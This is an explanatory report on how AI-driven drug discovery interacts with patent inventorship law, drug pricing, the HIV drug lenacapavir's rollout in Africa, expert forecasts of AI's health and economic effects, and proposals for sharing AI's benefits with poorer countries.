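Only a person can be an inventor under US patent law, however much of the work an AI did. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier rules on this with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. An AI can supply ideas without becoming an inventor, and examiners must reject any application that names an AI as an inventor.

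The person must have "conceived" the invention, meaning they had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. The USPTO's earlier guidance, from 2024, adapted the test for joint inventors to ask whether the person had contributed significantly compared with the AI. The USPTO now uses that test only when several people worked on an invention, because an AI can't be a joint inventor.

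Suppose a researcher asks a model for a protein that blocks a given target, and files a patent application for the first answer. She supplied the goal but the model produced the design, so it is hard to see how she conceived the protein. A colleague who studies 300 designs, works out why two of them should bind well, changes them and tests the results has a much better claim to having conceived those proteins.

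Many cases will fall in between. *USPTO issues superseding guidance on inventorship for AI-assisted inventions*, a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, suggests that writing an insightful prompt, or recognising and pursuing a valuable AI result, may now be enough to make someone an inventor. That reading is more generous than the guidance, which doesn't mention prompts and which courts don't have to follow. The USPTO normally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so a company may discover that its patent is invalid only years later, when a competitor challenges it in court. By then the company may have spent a billion dollars on clinical trials. It therefore has good reason to keep detailed records of what its scientists contributed, and some reason to exaggerate their contributions. Anthropic can list Claude as the author of a mathematics paper, but the USPTO would reject a drug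 company's patent application that named an AI as the inventor.

The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor. Its Legal Board of Appeal confirmed this in 2021, when it rejected two applications from the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The office doesn't check whether the named person made the invention. Europe has no single rule on how much a person must contribute, and national courts decide disputes about it. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to produce the invention. This seems more lenient than the American test, since a person can cause an AI to find a solution without having the solution in mind.

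Applicants who want patents in several countries have to plan for the strictest one. A company usually files in one country first and then has a year to file elsewhere while keeping its original date. The USPTO won't accept that earlier date if the foreign application names only an AI as the inventor. If it names a person and an AI, the US application must name only the person. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) describes the guidance as a significant change for people who manage patents worldwide.

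If no human conceived an invention, nobody can get a valid US patent on it, and anyone can use it once it is public. The company that ran the AI could instead keep the invention secret or rely on the years of protection that regulators give new drugs. It could also patent what its scientists worked out later, such as the dose, the manufacturing process or the type of patient who benefits. Competitors can often work around such patents. However, a drug needs so many human decisions during trials that few AI-designed medicines will end up with no patents.

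### Do AI companies want a share?

In their ordinary contracts, the leading AI companies claim no share of what customers discover. Under OpenAI's services agreement, the customer "owns all Output", and OpenAI hands over any rights it might have. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain the same promise. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such contracts, quotes equivalent wording from Anthropic's commercial terms. An archived version from Anthropic adds that the company doesn't expect to obtain any rights in customers' content.

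These clauses apply only between the AI company and its customer. They transfer the AI company's rights "if any", so a customer can own a molecule under the contract but still be unable to patent it.

The idea of a larger share came from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (18 January 2026), she wrote that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." At a panel in Davos, she gave the example of taking a "license to the drug that is discovered", according to The Information.

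Many readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of any discovery made with ChatGPT. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that Friar had meant possible partnerships with large organisations. He said "that's not something we're doing today" and that any such deal would be a special agreement that did not affect individual users (The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*). On 3 February Sam Altman was more specific, saying that OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" in return, though it had no such partnerships at the time (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). He argued that frontier discoveries would need so much capital that OpenAI would sometimes act as an investor (UNN's *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties*).

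OpenAI may have made such a deal since then. It formed a partnership with the drug company Novo Nordisk, and neither company answered when The Daily Upside asked whether OpenAI would get part of the sales (*OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*). OpenAI has also reportedly begun to let some large customers pay only when the AI succeeds, but the example in TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* is payment for handling a customer support request, which is very different from a share in a medicine.

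Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, predicted that the plan would fail. There is good reason to agree, since several companies sell models of similar quality for a fixed price, and a drug company that can pay has little reason to give up a percentage of its sales. The offer would appeal more to a start-up with a good idea and no money, which could gain access to AI it couldn't otherwise afford. But OpenAI would earn most from drugs with large sales, so it probably wouldn't choose to support treatments for poor patients.

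A royalty wouldn't necessarily make medicines more expensive. A 3% royalty on a drug with sales of $1 billion a year is $30 million a year. If the seller already charges as much as insurers will pay, most of that comes out of its profit.

AI companies can also avoid the question by owning drugs themselves. Anthropic bought the biotech start-up Coefficient Bio in April 2026, reportedly for $400 million in stock (Ellis-Taitt, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, 2026). It then bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one employee that is developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*, 2026). Ellis-Taitt also reports that Edward Kliphuis, a biotech investor at Sofinnova, expects a leading AI company to buy a whole pharmaceutical company in 2027.

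Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026) reports that nine of the ten largest drug companies already use Claude. Anthropic now does its own drug research too, so it works in the same field as these customers. Its commercial terms forbid it to train models on customers' content. After the dispute over whether OpenAI had learned from Buckmaster's drafts, drug companies will probably want ways to verify such promises.

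### Two HIV medicines, 25 years apart

In 1996 doctors began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs, which turned a fatal infection into one that people could live with for decades. In 2000 a year of treatment still cost about $10,000 to $15,000 per person. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so the Indian company Cipla could legally copy the drugs. In February 2001 it offered the combination for $350 a year to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières and for $600 to governments. Thirty-nine drug companies were then suing South Africa over a law that would have allowed cheaper imports, and they dropped the case two months later. By the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were getting it.

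Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead Sciences, prevents HIV infection with two injections a year. Its US list price is more than $28,000 a year, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation partners with Indian drugmakers to speed rollout* (2025). Two Indian companies, Hetero and Dr. Reddy's, have agreed to sell generic versions for about $40 a year.

| | HIV combination treatment | Lenacapavir for prevention |
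|---|---|---|
| First in use | 1996 | June 2025 |
| Original price per year | $10,000–15,000 (in 2000) | More than $28,000 |
| Generic price per year | $350–600 | About $40 |
| Generic price available | Offered in 2001 | Planned for 2027 |
| Wait | About 5 years for the offer, longer for most patients | About 2 years |

Gilead made the shorter wait possible by licensing six generic manufacturers in October 2024 (India Med Today, *Generic Injectable HIV-Prevention Drug to Be Priced at $40 Annually from 2027*), eight months before US regulators approved the drug for prevention. Gilead also taught the manufacturers how to make the drug, as the Access to Medicine Foundation notes, so they could prepare while regulators were still reviewing the evidence. The licences are royalty-free, according to the O'Neill Institute (2025) at Georgetown University.

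A licence alone would probably not have brought the price down to $40 so soon. A generic manufacturer has to build up production before it knows how much it will sell, and a small factory has high costs per dose. The Gates Foundation (2025) reduced this risk for Hetero with upfront funding and a guaranteed sales volume. Other funders gave Dr. Reddy's financial, technical and regulatory help, according to Health Policy Watch's *Support for Indian Manufacturers to Produce Cheap Generics of HIV 'Miracle' Drug*. People also need a short course of pills at the start, which will cost no more than $17 from Dr. Reddy's, according to Fierce Pharma's *Generics makers to sell Gilead's Yeztugo at $40 a year*. The first year should therefore cost at most $57.

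The low price applies only where Gilead allows it. Critics quoted in Make Medicines Affordable's *Activists Demand $40-a-year Generic Price for Breakthrough HIV Prevention Drug* object that the licence covers only 115 countries and 5 territories. It excludes Brazil, for example, where volunteers took part in one of the main trials.

### Would cheaper discovery make drugs cheap?

The American and Indian versions of lenacapavir contain the same molecule and share the same history of research and trials, but the US list price is 700 times the Indian price of $40. The difficulty of discovering the drug therefore can't explain the difference. American insurers often negotiate discounts, but ordinary discounts come nowhere near closing the gap. Unless it is subsidized, the $40 price has to cover the cost of making the drug at a large scale. Nearly all the rest of the US price exists because Gilead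 has no generic competitors there.

A hypothetical example shows why a drug could stay expensive even if AI discovered it for free. Suppose a year's supply of a pill costs $40 to make. Insurers will pay $20,000 a year for each of 100,000 patients in rich countries, and 900,000 patients elsewhere can pay $100 each. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it earns about $2 billion a year at $20,000 but only $60 million at $100, so it will choose the high price and leave out 90% of the patients. The cost of discovering the drug doesn't affect this choice, because the company has already spent that money.

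If the company can charge different prices in different countries, it can earn another $54 million by selling to the other 900,000 patients at $100. It also loses almost no sales by licensing generic manufacturers in poor countries. Companies often leave middle-income countries out of these licences because some patients there can pay a lot.

Cheaper research affects which drugs exist. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, has doubled about every nine years, largely because of trials. The usual estimate of $2.6 billion per drug, from a 2016 study, includes about $1.1 billion for work before human trials and $1.5 billion for the trials. If AI eliminated the cost of all the pre-trial work, that estimate would fall by a little over 40%. A 2020 study by other researchers put the median total at about $1 billion.

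Better success rates could save more. Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, thinks AI could double the success rate of drug candidates from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. That would roughly halve the trial costs behind each approved drug. If early work were also free, the total cost per approved drug would fall to about $0.7 billion. Sales of a drug for a disease with too few patients to recover $2.6 billion might well recover that amount.

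Lower costs could also reduce prices by bringing in competitors. Gilead launched the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi in 2013 at $84,000 per course of treatment. Other companies developed different drugs for the same disease without waiting for a patent to expire, and in 2017 AbbVie launched one at $26,400. If AI makes it easier to find a second and third molecule for the same target, such competition could start sooner, though every competitor would still have to pay for its own trials. This is the best argument that AI will make new drugs cheaper in rich countries. A two-thirds price cut is valuable, but generic copies can lower prices much further.

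Faster development could give companies more years to sell a drug at a high price. Narasimhan estimates that getting from a drug candidate to approval could take seven or eight years instead of twelve. If a company files a 20-year patent at the start, a 12-year process leaves 8 years of protected sales, while an 8-year process leaves 12. Legal extensions would reduce the difference. Patients would get the drug four years earlier but wait just as long for the cheap version.

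### Ways to lower the price

**Voluntary licences** worked quickly for lenacapavir, but the patent owner chooses the countries and can refuse. A **patent pool** simplifies licensing by collecting the rights to several drugs in one place. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates with the owners and passes the licences to generic manufacturers. This is especially useful for HIV, where one pill may contain three drugs with different owners. The pool obtained a licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir in 2014, less than a year after its US approval, and by 2017 manufacturers had agreed to sell a combination pill containing it for about $75 a year. But owners must agree to join a pool, and when the World Health Organization created one for COVID-19 products in 2020, none of the leading vaccine makers took part.

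A government can issue a **compulsory licence**, which lets another company make a patented drug without the owner's agreement but requires it to pay the owner a royalty. India did this in 2012 for Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib, and the price of a month's treatment fell by 97%, from about 280,000 rupees to 8,800. The threat of a licence can also persuade an owner to lower its price. Governments rarely issue these licences, partly because they fear trade retaliation. The licences work best for simple pills. They may do less for the proteins that AI models are now being trained to design, because a licence gives a manufacturer the right to use a patent but not the secret process for growing a protein such as an antibody.

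**Public purchase** works well with a licence. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries if manufacturers accepted a long-term price cap of $3.50 a dose. Companies could then build factories knowing they had a buyer. At lenacapavir's generic price, guaranteeing a year's supply of a drug for two million people would cost $80 million, which a large foundation could afford. To avoid paying for doses that nobody uses, the buyer has to be sure that the drug works and that clinics can deliver it.

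**Prizes** can replace the high price instead of just lowering it through negotiation. In the invented example, insurers in rich countries would pay $20 billion over ten years to treat 100,000 people. A $5 billion prize in exchange for the patent, plus ten years of pills for all one million patients at $40 per patient per year, would cost $5.4 billion. But a company expecting $20 billion won't accept $5 billion, and each government would prefer that another one paid.

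Prizes are therefore more promising where companies expect to earn little. New antibiotics are an example, since doctors try to use them as rarely as possible. In 2022 England's health service began paying about £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much it used. A company with such a contract doesn't need high sales to recover its costs.

AI could make these alternatives much more affordable. A prize or a publicly funded trial programme has to cover development costs but not monopoly profits. If development costs fell from $2.6 billion to $0.7 billion per drug, the same public budget would pay for nearly four times as many medicines, and governments could have generic manufacturers sell them at a low price from the first day. Anthropic's announced neglected-disease programmes could provide some of the candidates, but The Decoder reports that they focus on work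 before human trials, so a government, a charity or another company would still have to pay for those trials.

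## Which countries and patients the benefits reach

In its tenth survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, LEAP asked its forecasters how much people would gain from slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert expected rapid progress to bring much better health and faster economic growth, and to boost growth more in rich countries than in poorer ones. But many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from the major infectious diseases.

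### What the panel expects from rapid progress

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin.

The slow forecast implies that deaths will fall by about 1.5% a year, and the rapid one by about 5.8%. AIDS deaths fell at the faster rate between 2004 and 2024, from about 2.1 million a year to 630,000, mostly because health services got existing drugs to many more people. For the rapid forecast to come true, deaths from all three diseases combined would have to fall that quickly for 27 years.

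Life expectancy in the United States is now 79, about 13 years higher than in 1946. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Many forecasters thought richer Americans would gain more than poorer ones, while optimists expected AI to address the main causes of death in ways most people could afford. The question covered only the United States, so the answers don't show whether people in poorer countries would gain as much. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (Kanaan, 2024) forecasts that life expectancy will rise most where it is now lowest, but this forecast covers health in general rather than the effects of AI.

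The median expert's forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would speed up growth in both rich and developing economies, but that developing economies would catch up more slowly than at recent rates. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Developing economies grew by nearly 6% a year in the 2000s and by 4.4% in 2025, and the forecast for them in the same scenario is about 6%. At the recent rates of 4.4% and 2%, developing countries' output would double relative to that of rich countries in about 30 years. At 6% and 5%, it would take about 73 years.

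These growth forecasts are very uncertain. If progress is rapid, the median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies and 11% in developing ones. Forecasters didn't expect the extra wealth to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Most of their median forecasts put average life satisfaction worldwide at about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 in 2040, up from 5.44 in 2025.

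These figures are conditional forecasts, and the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Forecasters had to guess what would happen in the decades after that, when slow progress could speed up. Someone who imagines rapid AI progress may also imagine richer governments and better clinics, and her forecast of deaths will reflect all of these, so the figures don't isolate AI's effect. The difference of more than a million deaths a year shows that experts associate rapid AI progress with much better health, but AI itself may not account for all of it.

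Experts who agree on how fast AI will improve can still disagree about the results. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from around the world, cites a survey on AI's economic effects in which most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how far AI would advance.

### From an approved drug to a patient

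The HIV prevention injection lenacapavir is a recent example of how long a new drug takes to reach patients. AI didn't discover it, but an AI-designed drug would have to go through the same steps. Gilead's early generic licences gave lenacapavir a better start than most new drugs get.

Zambia and Eswatini launched lenacapavir on 1 December 2025. By April 2026, eight African countries had started more than 11,000 people on the drug, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), which projected more than 600,000 starts in ten countries during the year. Nearly 66,000 people had started by July, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026). UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that 175,000 people in nine countries had received the drug by October.

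That is less than a third of the projection for the year. It is also about 6% of the 3 million people whom the United States and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, want to reach by the end of 2028. The United Nations' AIDS agency, UNAIDS (2026), thinks at least 20 million people need some form of drug-based HIV prevention by 2030. About 36,000 people a month started on lenacapavir between July and October, and that monthly number must triple to meet the 2028 target. The target counts people reached, but each of them needs another injection every six months to stay protected.

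Somebody has to buy the drug before patients can get it. Poorer countries had $17.6 billion to spend on HIV in 2025, about 20% less than the $21.9 billion a year they will need by 2030, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV Factsheet* (2026). About 60% of the money came from their own budgets. International funding fell by 18% in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades. Rigby reported for Reuters in June 2026 that the number of people using HIV prevention drugs in 62 countries fell from 3.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. That drop of 1.2 million is nearly seven times the number of people lenacapavir had reached by October.

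The price of lenacapavir itself has become a smaller problem, at least in countries that can buy generic versions. At $40 per person a year, treating 20 million people would cost $800 million, less than 4% of the yearly HIV budget UNAIDS recommends for 2030. Brazil, which Gilead's licence excludes, is considering a compulsory licence, according to UNAIDS (2026).

The next obstacle is supply. A clinic in Mbarara, Uganda, received 40 doses of the HIV-prevention injection in April and used them quickly. It received another 70 in June, which lasted less than ten days (Associated Press, via ABC News, *Promising new HIV-prevention drug is hard to find where it's most needed*, 2026). A builder whose wife had just tested positive asked for the injection, but none was left. Eswatini has set aside 10,000 doses so that people who have started can get their second injection, which leaves fewer for new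 patients. In November, health officials from Uganda, Kenya and Malawi warned against encouraging demand that their health systems couldn't meet (The Observer, *HIV jab demand outstrips supply in Uganda, Kenya and Malawi*, 2026).

Supply of lenacapavir should improve in 2027. US regulators tentatively approved the first generic version on 2 November 2026, and a first delivery reached Zambia later that month. That was only a year after Gilead's own version arrived in the region, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). But the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable warns in *Lenacapavir* (2026) that a lack of the tablets patients take at the start could undermine the rollout of the generic injections.

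Patients also need an HIV test, because the drug is for people who don't have the virus. In Mozambique, a clinic does a rapid test and then sends a dried blood sample to a laboratory. The patient can start the drug only when the second result comes back negative. Fewer people there started the drug in the weeks before July, partly because it was scarce and partly because clinics were short of supplies for taking blood samples.

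Patients also need clinics that they can reach and are willing to visit. The first nine countries had trained more than 10,000 health workers and opened about 900 sites by July. In Kenya, clinic hours often clashed with the working hours of the people most at risk, such as sex workers, and many feared someone would find out why they had come. The country added evening services, mobile teams and staff whom these groups already trusted, and more than 4,000 people from these groups started on the drug. In Eswatini, the king publicly endorsed HIV prevention drugs. AI can help write leaflets in local languages, but it can't easily replace a nurse whom patients have known for years.

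### Why forecasters doubted that new drugs would do most of the work

LEAP's sceptics argued that people die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria largely because they are poor and their health systems are weak. Current HIV figures support this argument. In 2025, 88% of people with HIV knew they had it, 78% were taking treatment and 74% had suppressed the virus. Treatment reached 32.1 million people, but about 9 million went without, although effective drugs have existed for 30 years. Similarly, people still die of tuberculosis even though a six-month course of pills cures most patients.

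Funding cuts can therefore do a lot of harm even when science is advancing. Researchers modelled how US cuts would affect tuberculosis in 26 countries. In the worst case, they projected more than 10 million extra cases and about 2.2 million deaths by 2030, according to WBHM's *TB is the #1 killer among infectious diseases*. Even if services recovered quickly, about 100,000 more people would die.

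More money for existing treatments could save many lives. *The case for optimal investment in combating HIV, tuberculosis, and malaria* estimates that the best use of the money available could save 23 million lives from 2027 to 2029. The Global Fund gave the same figure when it asked donors for $18 billion for those years. Donors pledged $11.34 billion at its summit in November 2025.

The sceptics' argument is probably right for the next ten years but weaker for 2050. On LEAP's average times for trials and approval, a drug that starts human trials in 2035 could reach patients in the mid-2040s. A new drug can also make a weak health system matter less. A sex worker in Mbarara told the Associated Press that it is easy to forget a daily pill, and an injection every six months solves that problem. A tuberculosis vaccine that worked well in adults would depend even less on the health system, because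 a nurse could protect someone in one or two visits instead of supervising six months of pills. AI developers and drug companies that want to reduce deaths in poor countries should look for treatments that are easy to store and give, not only ones that bind well to their targets.

AI could also save lives without discovering drugs. It has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The United Nations panel reports that this screening, combined with an existing care network that could treat the people the AI identified, saved the sight of thousands. In studies in Kenya, patients did better when health workers had an AI assistant. Several LEAP forecasters suggested that AI could also reduce deaths indirectly, by reducing poverty. That is plausible, but it depends on whether poor countries share in the economic growth from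 AI.

### Will the gains spread or concentrate?

Some discoveries spread easily because they are cheap to copy. In 2025 India's government texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who didn't need a computer to receive them. Competition between AI companies also lowers prices, and open-weight models give poorer countries an alternative to American companies. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building trillion-dollar models. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools adapted to local languages and needs that work through voice calls, text messages and basic phones.

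But the owners of AI models, chips and patents could take most of the profits. If a Kenyan hospital saves money by using an American company's model, the company can raise its price and keep part of the saving, unless the hospital can switch to a competitor. AI could also take away the kinds of work that have made poorer countries richer. The Philippines, for example, employs nearly 2 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of which AI can now do. Some LEAP forecasters also expected robots to bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

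The best international data on who uses AI come from Microsoft (2026), which estimates the share of working-age people who have used a generative AI product. The figures for 2025 are from the previous edition. The Global North and Global South are roughly the world's richer and poorer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
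| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the global North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points. But use grew by about 18% in the South and 20% in the North, so the ratio hardly changed. If the South keeps gaining users at this pace, it will reach the North's early 2026 level in late 2030. This is evidence that poorer countries won't be shut out of AI, but also that falling prices won't quickly close the gap.

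The numbers are rough because Microsoft estimates them from its own products' usage data, adjusted for its market share. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts a student who asked a chatbot one question the same as a chemist who uses AI all day.

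A country doesn't need to build AI to use it a lot. In the United Arab Emirates, 70.1% of working-age people used AI in early 2026, while the United States, which makes many of the best models, ranked 21st with 31.3%. Use also grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, partly because models had become better at Asian languages.

The ability to build and control AI is much more concentrated. According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The panel also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main international discussions about governing AI. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test their models in only a small fraction of them. About a quarter of the world's population is still offline and so can't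 use even free online models.

The panel stresses that access to AI isn't enough. It found measurable benefits in health care where clinics could already refer patients and follow up on their treatment, and where the AI's translations were reliable. At the report's launch, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Gill said "AI will not close divides by itself" (UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026)). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, internet connections, skills and management as obstacles. Better models alone won't remove these obstacles, which take years to fix.

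There is less evidence about lost export jobs. The panel cites International Monetary Fund research that finds fewer jobs exposed to AI in developing economies than in rich ones. In Latin America, the exposed workers are mostly urban, educated and in formal jobs. If AI replaces them, a minority of workers will be affected, but they will lose some of the best jobs available. Most studies of AI and work cover the United States and Europe, so losses in poorer countries could go unnoticed for a while. Lost export jobs are a serious risk, but these studies don't show large-scale losses so far.

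On current data, poorer countries are gaining access to AI but very little control over it. Cheap forecasts and medical advice will probably spread widely by 2030, but the owners of models and new drugs will probably keep the profits unless someone makes them share.

### Who would pay to share the benefits

A benefit-sharing plan needs someone to pay, an event that triggers payment and someone who can enforce it. The table compares the main ideas, along with an older tax on airline tickets that shows how such a plan can work.

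| Plan | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who enforces it | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign one | Profits above a set share of the world economy | Courts, if the contract is binding | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Global Fund on AI | Governments, companies and foundations | A decision to donate | Nobody | Target of $3 billion | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
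| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that give up shares | A national law | The national government | Varies | Alaska has paid its residents from oil money since 1982 |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, from its stake in OpenAI | Its own decision to spend | Mainly its own board | $25 billion | $40.5 million in a first round of grants in 2025 |
| Airline ticket levy | Passengers in countries that adopt it | The sale of a ticket | National tax authorities | Set by law | More than $1 billion for global health |

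In 2020, researchers at Oxford University proposed the windfall clause, under which a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Shareholders might accept this because such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs little when the company makes it. If a clause took 20% of any profits above 1% of the world economy, or about $1.2 trillion a year, a company with profits of $1.5 trillion would pay $60 billion, but one with $200 billion would pay nothing. Even the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $100 billion in July 2026, is far below that threshold. A clause like this would be useful in a world that AI had completely transformed, but it would provide no money for injections today.

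Companies can also change their promises. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may be worth more or less than the old promise, but outsiders had no way to hold OpenAI to the original terms. A windfall clause would need to give someone outside the company the right to sue to enforce it.

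The Global Fund on AI, a proposal by the UN Secretary-General, would help developing countries pay for computing power, data and skills. Five US technology companies were investing at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026, according to the United Nations panel, so the fund's $3 billion target equals less than two days of their spending. But $3 billion could do a lot for universities that now have almost no computing power. The Global Fund's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. The Cali Fund, which is also voluntary, asks companies that profit from genetic data to give 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue to protect nature, and its first contribution was $1,000 from an AI start-up.

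A public wealth fund is easier to enforce, because a government can pass a law and collect the money. The fund invests it and spends the returns on public services or cash payments. Alaska pays most of its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. If the United States set up a similar fund with shares in AI companies, Americans would benefit even if they lost their jobs, which makes wealth funds a good answer to inequality within rich countries. They are a poor answer to inequality between countries, because people in Malawi would not benefit from the American fund and Malawi has no large AI companies to tax.

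A treaty could move money from rich countries to poor ones, as in the scenario where licensed AI companies pay a 25% tax. The obstacle is that the United States and China would have to agree, since their companies make nearly all the leading models. Meanwhile, international aid fell by 23% in 2025, according to UNAIDS.

Company and foundation programmes can start sooner because they don't need anyone's permission. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline for spending it. Its first round of grants that year, $40.5 million from a separate programme, went to 208 US nonprofits. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have promised $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 per clinic, enough to be useful if the clinics already have staff, power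 and medicines. These donors choose which diseases and countries to help and can change their minds, and the patients who depend on them can't vote them out.

The airline ticket levy is the most promising model for poor countries because it has a simple trigger, tax authorities enforce it, and it raises money every year without a new appeal to donors. France introduced the levy in 2006 and several other countries followed. Much of the money goes to Unitaid, an international agency that buys and develops treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Unitaid is now helping to fund the introduction of lenacapavir.

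A similar 1% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion a year. At $40 per person, that would buy lenacapavir for 25 million people, more than the 20 million UNAIDS wants to protect, but it wouldn't pay for the tests or nurses. Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, who are mostly in richer countries. The hardest part would be persuading governments to adopt the levy. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies' sales, so a country acting alone could lose more in trade than it raised for health.
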